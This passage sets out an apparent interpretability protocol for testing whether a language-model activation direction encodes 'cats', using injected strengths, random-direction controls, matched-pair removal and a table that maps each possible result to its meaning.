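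$$a^* = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40}\hat v\cdot\bigl(h_{+,i} - h_{-,i}\bigr)$$

If the natural amount is close to zero or negative, the direction doesn't track cats in these texts, which already counts against the claim. Otherwise, suitable strengths are half the natural amount, the natural amount, twice the natural amount, and several times the length of an activation. The last of these approximates the isolated reading.

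4. Read the 100 texts with and without the direction. Do this at the layer where the direction is added and again about ten layers later, after checking that the reader works at both. Repeat everything with 19 random directions. This requires $100 \times 4 \times 2 \times 20 = 16{,}000$ readings, plus 200 without any direction. Using the random directions at the natural amount only reduces the 16,000 to 4,600.

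5. Use the matched pairs. Add the natural amount to the version without cats and compare the reading with that of the cat version. Then remove the same amount from the cat version and see whether the reading loses its cats.

6. Repeat the test with a direction whose meaning is already well established and whose natural amount is similar. If the reader misses that one too, its silence about the first direction means nothing.

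7. Run the remaining controls, including the reversed direction, a second reader and a prediction about steering.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| "Cats" appears at the natural amount in both kinds of text, more often than with any random direction, and goes away when we remove the direction from cat texts | Strong support for "cats" |
| The descriptions change to "pets" or "animals" as often as to "cats" | Support for a broader meaning only |
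| "Cats" appears only in the texts about dogs and vets | The direction's effect depends on context, so "cats" alone is a misleading name |
| "Cats" appears only at the largest strength | The isolated reading depends on losing the context and says little about ordinary use |
| "Cats" appears where we add the direction but not ten layers later | The reader associates the direction with cats, but there is no sign that the model carries the concept forward |
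| Cat texts still read as "cats" after removal, although adding the direction to other texts works | The direction can convey the concept, but other parts of the activation convey it too |
| Random directions produce "cats" about as often | The reading comes from the reader or from the disturbance |
| The reader names the well-established direction but never "cats", at any strength in context | Evidence against "cats" |

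The result at the natural amount matters most. At that strength, the altered activation contains about as much of the direction as the activation from a real text about cats, so adding too much of the direction can't explain a change in the reading. If "cats" appears only at twice that amount, it would be worth trying texts in which cats are more prominent before giving up the claim, because the 40 pairs may mention them only in passing.
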